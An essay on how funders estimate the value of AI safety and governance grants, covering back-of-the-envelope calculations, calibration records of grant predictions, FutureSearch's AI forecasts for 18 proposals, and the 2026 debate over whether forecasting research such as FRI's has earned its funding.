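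Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) works through a grant for a trial of statins, a common type of heart drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff assumed that 3.3 million patients would take the drug and that it would cut their risk of death by 0.6 percentage points, preventing about 19,900 deaths a year. They counted 27 years of healthy life for each death prevented, which made the annual benefit worth $54 billion in Coefficient's units. They expected the grant to bring the treatment forward by one year, with a 40% chance of success and a total cost of $7 million, which gives a return of about 3,000.

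More than a year later, staff thought they should have used a 30% chance of success and a speed-up of three years, because the researcher had few other sources of money. They also expected widespread use to take ten years longer, by which time fewer people would have tuberculosis. If cases fall by 2% a year, as staff had assumed, these changes raise the return to about 5,700. The revised speed-up alone tripled the estimate, and the length of the speed-up depends on what other funders would have done, which no trial of the drug can measure.

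Coefficient's staff try optimistic and pessimistic inputs to see how much the result changes. A grant to improve testing for lead in paint had an estimated return of about 6,500, and changing any single input to its pessimistic value left the grant above the bar. But if half as many countries as expected adopt the test, and the test deserves half as much credit for the reduction in lead, the return falls to about 1,600, which is below the bar. An evaluator should therefore vary several inputs together, especially if the same piece of bad news would affect all of them.

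Coefficient Giving says its cost-effectiveness methods are most developed for global health and wellbeing. Staff working on tuberculosis can start from the number of patients and the current death rate. An evaluator of AI policy has no comparable figure for the catastrophe a rule might prevent. But Coefficient's question about how long a policy will last still applies, since Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months.

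The main argument for these calculations is that they make people state where they expect the benefit to come from. In *how valuable are botecs*, a participant in a residency programme describes estimating that each hour spent running joint hiring rounds for AI safety organisations would save others between 2 and 16 hours. The participant concluded that the project wasn't worth pursuing on those grounds, but thought such calculations were useful mostly because they clarified the source of a project's impact. Other residents had spent many hours on projects before realising that they would not achieve much.

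Critics can reply that the final number attracts more attention than the reasoning. A grant officer who likes a project and knows that it must return 2,000 can assume a three-year speed-up instead of a one-year one, and both assumptions may be defensible. The highest estimates in a large batch are also likely to be too high, because a group can reach the top through lucky errors as well as good work. *Shrinkage*, or pulling noisy estimates towards the batch average, can reduce this error but not the bias from choosing favourable assumptions. Some of what makes a policy group good, such as judgement in a crisis, is also hard to express as an input, so Coefficient's staff consider leadership and track record separately.

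A funder can limit these problems by asking a second person, who doesn't know the grant officer's view, to choose the inputs independently. If one person's result is 500 and the other's is 5,000, the funder should find the input responsible for most of the gap and spend its remaining research time on that, instead of simply averaging the results. In a calculation like Sempere's, that input would probably be GovAI's effect on the outcome, so interviewing people at DeepMind would be a better use of the time than refining the estimate of the chance that AGI is built in Britain.

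## Can forecasts of a grant's results help a funder choose?

Nobody will ever observe how much safer GovAI made DeepMind, so nobody can check that input in Sempere's calculation. But a funder can check forecasts about nearer results, such as whether a group will hire two senior researchers by next December. Checking a large batch of these forecasts shows how well the funder's staff predict what grantees will do, but it is less clear whether this also helps them choose between grants.

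### Open Philanthropy's record

Staff at Open Philanthropy who recommended a grant could add predictions to their write-up, each with a probability and a deadline. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides Britain by January 2018. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions up to March 2022, of which 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 of these as true or false. They had set aside another 115, for reasons such as vague wording or the time needed to check them, and had not yet scored the remaining 487.

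| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Prieto considered the organisation reasonably well calibrated except above 90%, where only five of eight predictions came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each of those predictions had a 95% chance of coming true, the probability of three or more failing would be less than 1%.

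The middle of the table matters more to someone choosing between grants. Predictions in the three rows from 50% to 80% came true at nearly the same rate, so a reader learned very little if staff gave one grantee a 75% chance of reaching its milestone and another a 55% chance. Staff were better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, since predictions between 20% and 40% came true only a third of the time.

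The Brier score combines both kinds of accuracy. It is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens, because (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, which Prieto broke down as follows:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

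Miscalibration is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the rates at which events came true. Resolution measures how far the rates in each row are from the overall rate, and could have been as high as 0.25. Uncertainty depends only on how often events happen overall, and is at its maximum here because about half the predictions came true. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, and the staff's forecasts had about 13% less error than that. Almost all their remaining error came from low resolution.

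Luke Muehlhauser's explanation was that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, whereas resolution takes research, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. A reader commenting on *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Open Philanthropy's forum version of the review, suggested that staff may also have chosen to forecast the events they were least sure about. If so, the low resolution would partly reflect how hard the questions were.

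### Who writes and scores the predictions

The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, because they were in touch with the grantee. Marking an ambiguous 70% prediction as true instead of false improves its score by 0.40. If staff were this generous with one prediction in twenty, the average would improve by 0.02, which is more than half of Open Philanthropy's advantage over answering 50% every time.

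Staff also chose which predictions to make. Only 2% were about possible bad outcomes, too few to test whether staff were too optimistic or to learn much about grants that might backfire. In workshop slides, Prieto (2022) admitted to being "very scared of Goodhart's Law" for these reasons.

One remedy is for a colleague to read the write-up and ask for predictions about whatever seems most important. Open Philanthropy was trying a version of this in 2022, but Prieto expected that it would be hard to expand because outsiders lack context, much of the information is confidential and grant officers have little time to explain. A small funder could at least have a second staff member use the grantee's final report to score the predictions.

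Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published newer accuracy figures. It says its grantmakers still often forecast the results of grants, but in 2024 Open Philanthropy warned that its work on internal forecasting would be less public. The best recent figures come from GiveWell, whose *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. GiveWell's staff were slightly overconfident about both likely and unlikely events. For example, events to which they gave a 10–20% chance happened 25% of the time. They and their grantees were also often too optimistic about timelines. In one case staff forecast what their updated cost-effectiveness estimate would be by April 2023, but by then they had too little new data to update it.

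A funder can predict milestones well and still choose badly, because an event's probability doesn't measure its importance. A group that is 95% likely to publish three reports may be a worse choice than one with a 10% chance of fixing a dangerous law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* describes a pilot in science funding that used expected utility to try to address this, taking account of both a proposal's chance of success and its impact. In AI governance, a funder using this method would again face the problem of valuing the outcomes.

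Most forecasts of this kind also assume that the grant goes ahead, so they can't show its counterfactual impact.

### An AI forecaster tries 18 proposals

*Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a trial that FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, ran in the summer of 2026 on 18 AI safety proposals that were open on July 31. For each proposal, the company's software estimated the chance of a chosen outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the money or the full amount requested. The software averaged 78 searches per proposal, and all 54 estimates cost $57 in total. FutureSearch disclosed in a post that the trial's author works for the company. Most of the outcomes won't be known for two years.

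The general question was whether a named outside actor would take a publicly documented "costly action" that relied on the group's new work. This is a stricter test of uptake than a citation count, because someone who must give something up or risk embarrassment has a reason to check that the work is sound. For example, a member of parliament who signs a campaign's statement takes a small political risk, and an AI company that names an outside tool in its safety evaluation is vouching for that tool.

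FutureSearch then had to define a specific outcome for each group, and some of these were much less demanding. In eight of the 18 cases, a citation could be enough. AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, needed three citations from government bodies, national news outlets or policy processes. A newspaper risks almost nothing by citing a website. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, had a far harder target because it needed two official policy documents to cite its new work as a basis for action.

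### Why "if I fund it" has to be causal

An ordinary conditional forecast treats the condition as evidence about the world. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a staff member asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model's forecast was 62% if Congress passed a pause on training advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. The forecast was higher with a pause because the model rated one so unlikely, at 1.5%, that Congress would probably pass it only after a severe shock, and that shock could involve the damage. The model was not predicting that a pause would cause disasters.

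Forecasts of a grant's results can mislead in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all projects are strong and succeed 80% of the time, the rest are weak and succeed 20% of the time, and a grant changes neither rate. A funder identifies each kind correctly 90% of the time and funds the projects that look strong. Funded projects will then succeed 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and unfunded ones 26% of the time. A forecaster who knew only whether the funder had chosen a project would correctly predict this 48-point gap, which comes entirely from the funder's good judgement. If a funder mostly supported groups in trouble, funded projects could instead succeed less often than unfunded ones.

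FutureSearch tells its software to forecast each option separately, including how other people would react, as if it were advising the donor in person just before the decision. The company says the method works when one specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant facts, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. It concedes that the method is based on practice and not on theory. Many foundations decide by committee, so they don't meet the condition that one person decides.

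The effect of a grant can still be defined in several ways. By default, FutureSearch's forecasts assume that other donors may step in if this one refuses, and may follow if this one gives. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* explains that users can replace these assumptions, for example by stating that nobody else will fill the gap. That would usually lower the chance of success at $0 and make the grant look more valuable. Users can also describe themselves, which matters because $250,000 from a respected foundation might have quite different effects from the same amount from an unknown donor. The published run included no facts about the donor.

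### Reading the results

The table shows eight of the 18 proposals. The last column divides the gain by the amount requested.

| Organisation | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance at $0 | Chance if fully funded | Gain in points | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Its statements list 250 parliamentarians from outside the US | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
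| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
| Token taxes | An official document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, pilots or cites its method for verifying AI training | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
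| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has the largest gain of all 18 but ranks sixth per dollar. AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for newcomers to safety research, moves from joint twelfth on gain to first per dollar, with a figure of 20 in the last column. That figure is sensitive to small errors because the camp asked for only $50,000. An error of two points in its gain would change the figure by 4, which is more than ControlAI's figure.

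An average also doesn't show how the effect per dollar changes as a grant grows. On these estimates, the first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 points, or 6 per $100,000, and the next $750,000 adds 16, or about 2 per $100,000. A donor who gives the first $250,000 therefore gets nearly three times as much per dollar as one who gives the rest.

The table does not rank the groups, as FutureSearch says, because the outcomes differ in value. ControlAI's gain per dollar is ten times Forethought's, so the two would be equally good if Forethought's outcome were worth ten times as much. A donor could reasonably believe that. Two government policies based on careful research might do far more good than about 125 extra names on a statement, although someone who thinks public pressure is the main route to regulation would disagree. The camp's gain per dollar is about 64 times Forethought's. A difference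 in value is less likely to offset a gap that large, but it is still within the range of disagreement among Sempere's researchers.

The thresholds are arbitrary as well. ControlAI started with between 120 and 130 qualifying signatures, by FutureSearch's count. Suppose the final number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 90, which fits all three ControlAI forecasts and the 25 to 45 extra signatures FutureSearch expected from a $250,000 grant. With a target of 400 signatures instead of 250, the full $1 million would raise the chance of success by only about 10 percentage points, although it would bring in just as many signatures. The Tarbell Center, which supports reporting on AI, had a 78% chance of reaching its target without the donor, so a harder target might have shown a larger gain.

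Slow work also scores badly. Only work produced after August 1, 2026 counted, and the outside actor had to respond within 29 months, but the median citation to the British maternity research unit's articles took about 42 months. The GPAI Policy Lab expects usable prototypes between late 2027 and mid-2028, which leaves other organisations little time to adopt them. FutureSearch excluded any future use of the AI Futures Project's best-known reports because they came out before August. Private influence didn't count either. Many organisations already use Transluce's tools for examining AI systems, but the developers among them seldom name such tools in their published evaluations.

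The trial was more useful for finding out which groups needed the money. The forecast for Timaeus, a research group asking for $589,000, rose by only 3 points because the group had merged into a large new nonprofit since posting its proposal. A donor reading the old proposal could easily have missed the merger. Checking for such changes before reading applications closely seems well worth $3 per proposal.

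### How accurate are AI forecasters?

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on public questions about the next few months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, in a Metaculus tournament. The professionals' combined forecast was ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Quality varied widely among the bots, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Professionals also took the top four individual places.

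A second benchmark gives a similar result. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little updating. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

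There is less evidence about FutureSearch's own system. FutureSearch reports that the system beat leading general-purpose AI agents on thousands of questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the system's average score would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions, and Metaculus warns that bots with so few forecasts may have been lucky.

These results apply only partly to small organisations. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Thousands of people follow and write about such events. Some benchmark questions also come with a market price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they were given. There is no market on whether two governments will cite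 Forethought, and much of the relevant information is in private emails. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also points out that there is less evidence about AI forecasts of long-term or unusual events.

To compare its forecasts with another AI system's, FutureSearch gave a Claude agent the same instructions for three of the proposals. For the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude estimated a 28% chance of success at $0, compared with FutureSearch's 11%. The 17-point difference is larger than the effect FutureSearch expected from $2.47 million. Claude had found, and FutureSearch's software had missed, that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI Act. For ControlAI, Claude's 55% was probably too high because it relied on the group's own count of its supporters, while FutureSearch's 39% used a stricter count. Errors like these may partly cancel out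 when a funder subtracts one forecast from another, but nobody has shown that they do.

Even a long record of accurate forecasts would not directly test estimates of the difference a grant makes, because nobody sees the same proposal's results both with and without the grant. A funder could learn more by choosing at random among proposals it considers about equally good. When Geodesic, an AI safety startup, used conditional prediction markets to choose research projects, a commenter asked whether it would randomise some of its choices, and it decided not to. A lottery would also have to be large. If grants raised the chance of success from 40% to 55%, a funder would need about 170 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which is more than most funders of AI governance see in several years.

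Until somebody runs such a test, a funder should treat the estimated gain as an informed but untested opinion. The reasons given for the estimate can still be valuable, because staff can easily check a claim that a group has merged or already has enough money by phoning the group. As with other impact estimates, staff should make their own forecasts first and then look into any large differences from the software's.

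## Has forecasting research earned its funding?

In 2026, critics and defenders of forecasting grants argued over what a funder should conclude when an organisation can't publicly show that it improved a decision. The public evidence is too thin to show whether the grants were worth the money, though it is weaker for some kinds of forecasting work than for others. A funder could still check several of the defenders' claims.

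Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund before the argument began. It had planned to spend $8–10 million on AI tools to improve forecasting and reasoning, and its *Request for Proposals* closed to new applicants on February 7, 2026. On February 25, it announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since March 30, although Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason for the closure in either notice. Poor results could explain it, but so could a reorganisation or a shortage of staff, so the closure is weak evidence of whether the grants worked.

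### The argument for stopping

Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, for about a year, and has also made money on Polymarket, where people bet real money. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Abramovitch estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and thinks this is enough to expect clear results. By comparison, bed nets have saved about 200,000 lives, campaigners have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and AI bills have passed or nearly passed. Abramovitch can find no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something important.

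Some donors defend forecasting as hits-based giving, which means backing many risky projects in the hope that a few succeed enormously. Abramovitch replies that this approach works only if donors stop funding projects that don't succeed, and suspects that forecasting grants continue because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

The comparison with bed nets sets a standard that most AI governance groups would also fail. Abramovitch counts AI legislation as a visible result, but people can follow the progress of a bill such as the Chip Security Act without knowing which research affected it. A lack of public proof is still some evidence against forecasting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance of finding no public proof if forecasting research is useful and a 95% chance if it is useless. Finding none should then lower someone's confidence that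 it is useful from 50% to 39%. That is a real drop, but it is too small on its own to justify ending all the grants.

Abramovitch's complaint about how donors divided the money is harder to answer. Most of the money went to platforms, tools and studies, and little went to paying good forecasters to answer important questions. Two people who work at the Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to organisations, largely agreed. One said that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. The other said that Metaculus had received a lot of money in five years without clearly changing much. Both would benefit if donors moved money from platforms to applied work, but they also know the field well.

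### How much did donors spend?

Abramovitch based the grant totals on spreadsheets from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient, and was wrong about at least one recipient's funding. Abramovitch wrote in the post that the Swift Centre had received millions in funding, but a member of the centre's staff replied that it had not, and that most of its earnings came from client projects. Abramovitch accepted the correction.

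Another commenter guessed that perhaps $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future goes to forecasting, but only by counting METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. Another put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. The two figures may be closer than they look, because FRI's February 2025 grants, worth $10.08 million, cover three years. If the $15.9 million includes those grants, spreading them over three years reduces the 2025 figure to about $9.2 million.

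At $9.2 million a year, it would take almost 11 years to spend $100 million. Abramovitch's total could be right if earlier years or other donors added enough, but a funder should see a list of the grants before relying on that figure. The funder should also use the same definition of forecasting when counting costs and benefits. One commenter asked why AI 2027, which may have reached the US vice president, didn't count as a success. Anyone who counts it as one should also include its cost in the total.

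### What FRI says it has achieved

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and co-founder, wrote the most detailed defence in the discussion under Abramovitch's post. Rosenberg shares many of the concerns but says that much of FRI's influence is confidential. The table sorts the main claims by what an outsider can check.

| FRI's claim | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
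| It informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards that more capable models need | FRI's published research on AI and biological risk | Which companies used it and what they changed |
| Its tests of AI forecasters interested senior US national security officials | The tests and their results | Who the officials were and whether they acted |
| It has briefed the Congressional Budget Office and other American and British agencies | Little, unless an agency confirms the briefings | Whether any agency decided differently |
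| It did research that Coefficient commissioned to inform its grants | Little, unless Coefficient publishes details | Which grants changed |
| Its 2022 forecasting tournament helped prompt Coefficient's call for better AI benchmarks | The public call, which cites the tournament | Whether Coefficient would have made the call anyway |
| The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND reports and major newspapers cite it | All the citations | Whether they affected a decision |

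The claims that would matter most are also the hardest to check. An evaluator would expect this whether FRI gives valuable confidential advice or officials listen politely and then do what they had already planned. A trusted reviewer who could see the private evidence could help to determine which is happening. FRI says it already shares details of its case studies with its funders, and Abramovitch has offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see them.

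Some public evidence suggests that other researchers find FRI useful. METR (2025) worked with FRI on a pilot survey to help interpret METR's tests of whether AI can automate AI research. The survey asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would happen to AI progress and society in several hypothetical situations. METR put its own staff time into the project, so this is better evidence of usefulness than a citation. But METR is also a research group, so the survey would still have to affect a decision elsewhere to have an impact.

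The claim that FRI's tournament influenced the call for AI benchmarks is the best one to investigate first, because one funder made the decision and could say what it would otherwise have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the call led to $20 million in grants, that these were 1.5 times as valuable as whatever the money would otherwise have funded, and that the tournament made the call 10 percentage points more likely. FRI's contribution would then be worth about as much as $1 million in ordinary grants (0.10 × $20 million × 0.5). FRI now receives $3.4 million a year from Coefficient, so it would need several successes of that size each year to justify its cost.

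Rosenberg also argues that donors and governments spend billions on AI policy, so it makes sense to spend a small fraction of that on better predictions. Coefficient alone made roughly $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025. FRI would cover its cost if it made those grants 0.85% more valuable. This is plausible, but nobody can measure an improvement that small, and any research group that grantmakers read could make the same argument.

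Payments from users would be easier to check. The Swift Centre's clients presumably expected to get something for their money, and one commenter believes that AI companies pay FRI for forecasts too. FRI could publish what share of its income comes from the organisations it advises, without naming them. But such payments create a conflict of interest, since an AI company may prefer a forecast that makes its safeguards look sufficient.

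Forecasting research that influences decisions might still do harm. One reader argued that superforecasters are too relaxed about the risk of human extinction and that FRI's advice could have weakened AI companies' policies. Rosenberg answered that the work has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and subject experts tend to agree. This answer weakens the objection, though both groups could be wrong.

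Rosenberg acknowledges other weaknesses. FRI has struggled to identify people who forecast AI accurately and to fit its questions to what decision-makers need. Forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research that explains the reasoning behind them, but that research often doesn't exist. Rosenberg is also uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact in future.

Rosenberg proposes comparing FRI with data providers and think tanks. Bed nets would be the right comparison for a donor who might otherwise buy them. Rosenberg's choice is reasonable for a fund reserved for AI, but it doesn't show that FRI deserves the money. Abramovitch replied that Rosenberg had given no good reason to fund FRI ahead of other groups with diffuse benefits, and asked for an estimate of how much each changed decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made it.

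### Four kinds of forecasting grant

A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, objected that the critics were treating very different investments as one. Speaking personally, this commenter listed four kinds:

- *calibration*, which here means finding ways to make forecasts more accurate
- *diffusion*, or spreading the practice, for example through new platforms
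- *capacity*, or making forecasting part of how influential institutions work
- *public goods*, or supporting groups whose forecasts many other people use.

Much of Abramovitch's post is about diffusion. FRI mostly works on accuracy and public goods, though it also advises some institutions directly, so disappointment with a platform is weak evidence about FRI.

The Founders Pledge commenter, who is also a superforecaster, thinks donors should probably stop paying for finer accuracy, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% instead of 63%. The difference is also small when measured by the Brier score. If the true probability is 65%, forecasting 63% worsens the expected score by only 0.02², or 0.0004. Larger errors can still matter, since an institution might well act differently on a forecast of 40% instead of 10%.

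This commenter thought capacity grants looked more promising, having investigated one for a forecasting team at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed regarded good forecasts as nearly a side effect and valued the process more, because it made people ask useful questions and state their disagreements. If they are right, an evaluator who looked only at the team's Brier scores would miss most of the benefit. But an institution can easily convince itself that its reasoning has improved, so a funder should ask for an example of a decision that the forecasting work changed.

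### Forecasts that help to design experiments

The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, gave the clearest example of a practical use. Before running an experiment, researchers have to guess the size of the effect to decide how many people to recruit. Suppose they expect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and recruit 400 people per group, for about an 80% chance of detecting it. If the real effect is 0.1, their chance is only about 29%, and they would need almost 1,600 people per group to restore it to 80%. A good forecast could therefore keep them from wasting a study's whole budget.

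Vivalt says that combining several people's forecasts reduces the mean squared error by about 60%, and that further small adjustments remove about 60% of the remaining error. Together these would cut the error by about 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

Abramovitch suggested asking three smart people instead. Vivalt's evidence partly supports this, since even five forecasts provide much of the benefit of a large crowd. If people's errors are independent and a very large crowd would reduce the error by 60%, three people would reduce it by 40% and five by 48%, so a funder doesn't need a large platform to get most of the gain. But Vivalt points out that people know how useful a few forecasts can be, and how to correct for common biases, because of forecasting research.

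Another commenter doubted that the results would carry over to public platforms. Vivalt's forecasters often know the study's methods and setting, while a technical question on Metaculus may attract a few people who have barely looked into it. Vivalt also supports forecasting research and has a project of her own, although she isn't paid for it. She plans a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would address Abramovitch's main objection more directly than another study of accuracy would.

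### How accurate have FRI's panels been about AI?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted threats to humanity. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the progress that occurred.

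| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

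These four misses are probably closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have got all four wrong. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

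Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suited the formulas. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

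FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five while earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

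A later survey asked experts and superforecasters about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer, superforecasters by nearly twice as much as experts.

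In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of hard mathematics problems, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of them that month, a year after the survey. However LEAP eventually scores the question, mathematics progressed much faster than most of the panel expected. But a quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, so a funder who knew which experts to trust would have had better warning.

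Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. Recording such errors can also take less work. AI Digest ran a survey on AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse. One of its organisers estimates that setting up the 2026 version took roughly 40 to 80 hours, and still considered it only just worth doing. FRI recruits a broader and more carefully chosen panel, but needs to show that this leads to better decisions.

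### What accuracy says about impact

An accurate forecast is useful to a decision-maker only if it changes what they do. Suppose an AI company would pay $2 million for a safeguard if it thought the chance of a $50 million accident was above 4%. If a panel corrected the company's estimate from 10% to 30%, the estimate would be much more accurate, but the company would buy the safeguard either way. Correcting the estimate from 3% to 6% would lead the company to buy the safeguard, saving $1 million on average if the safeguard always worked (0.06 × $50 million − $2 million). Coefficient Giving made a similar point in its call for proposals, noting that a shift in a candidate's chance of winning from 45% to 60% has no clear policy implications for most people.

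Poor accuracy doesn't prove that the research was useless either. Rosenberg finds the panels' accuracy on AI underwhelming but thinks it useful to document how experts go wrong. An official who knows that experts have repeatedly underestimated AI can prepare for faster progress than those experts predict. This benefit will shrink once most officials know this, unless FRI can also identify whom to believe.

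FRI is trying to do this by finding the most accurate AI forecasters on its panel. The 2022 tournament gives some reason to doubt that this will work, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks. Choosing the best short-term forecasters would therefore not have favoured either side. This was a weak test, since only 38 questions had resolved and few of them concerned AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, but some funders expect to make their most important decisions before then.

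The forecasts Rosenberg considers most useful, such as how much a safeguard would reduce a risk, are also the hardest to score, because nobody can observe what happens both with and without the safeguard. FRI's record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore indirect evidence about the quality of its advice on safeguards. A panel might misjudge when AI will reach a dangerous level of ability and still give good advice about what to do when it does.

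Cheap AI forecasts make the case for future funding harder to judge. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster to produce, which would let officials ask exactly the question they care about and include confidential documents. If AI systems can match superforecasters on policy questions, and not only on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) benchmark, institutions may use forecasts much more, but donors will have less reason to pay for large human panels. FRI says that tools and tests for AI forecasting will become a much larger part of its work.

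Rosenberg promised a fuller account of FRI's impact, but FRI does not seem to have published one by early December 2026. Coefficient's current grants should last until about early 2028, so there is time to collect better evidence than a longer list of citations. Before each new study, FRI could ask the official or company it is advising what they plan to do and what forecast would change that plan. It could then give the dated answers to a reviewer, who could check how often the forecasts reached that threshold and whether the decisions changed.

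## What have published comparisons of these organisations found?

Several people have tried to evaluate AI safety and governance groups the way GiveWell evaluates health charities. Most worked alone in their spare time, using public documents and private conversations. They have described dozens of groups and influenced some donations. But they often disagreed about the same group, and none has produced a ranking that a donor who doesn't share the evaluator's views could rely on.

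### Early reviews

A writer known as Larks compared AI safety charities every year until 2021. The comparisons went through the charities one by one but gave no concrete measures of impact, as Trazzi (2025) noted in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*. Larks explained the decision to stop in a discussion under Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023). The reviews had become a huge and "somewhat painful" job, and Larks could not tell how many people they helped. Some donors said they had benefited, sometimes years later. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, once mentioned the reviews, but Larks knows of nothing Suleyman did as a result. Like many of the groups under review, Larks had plenty of attention but little evidence of having changed decisions.

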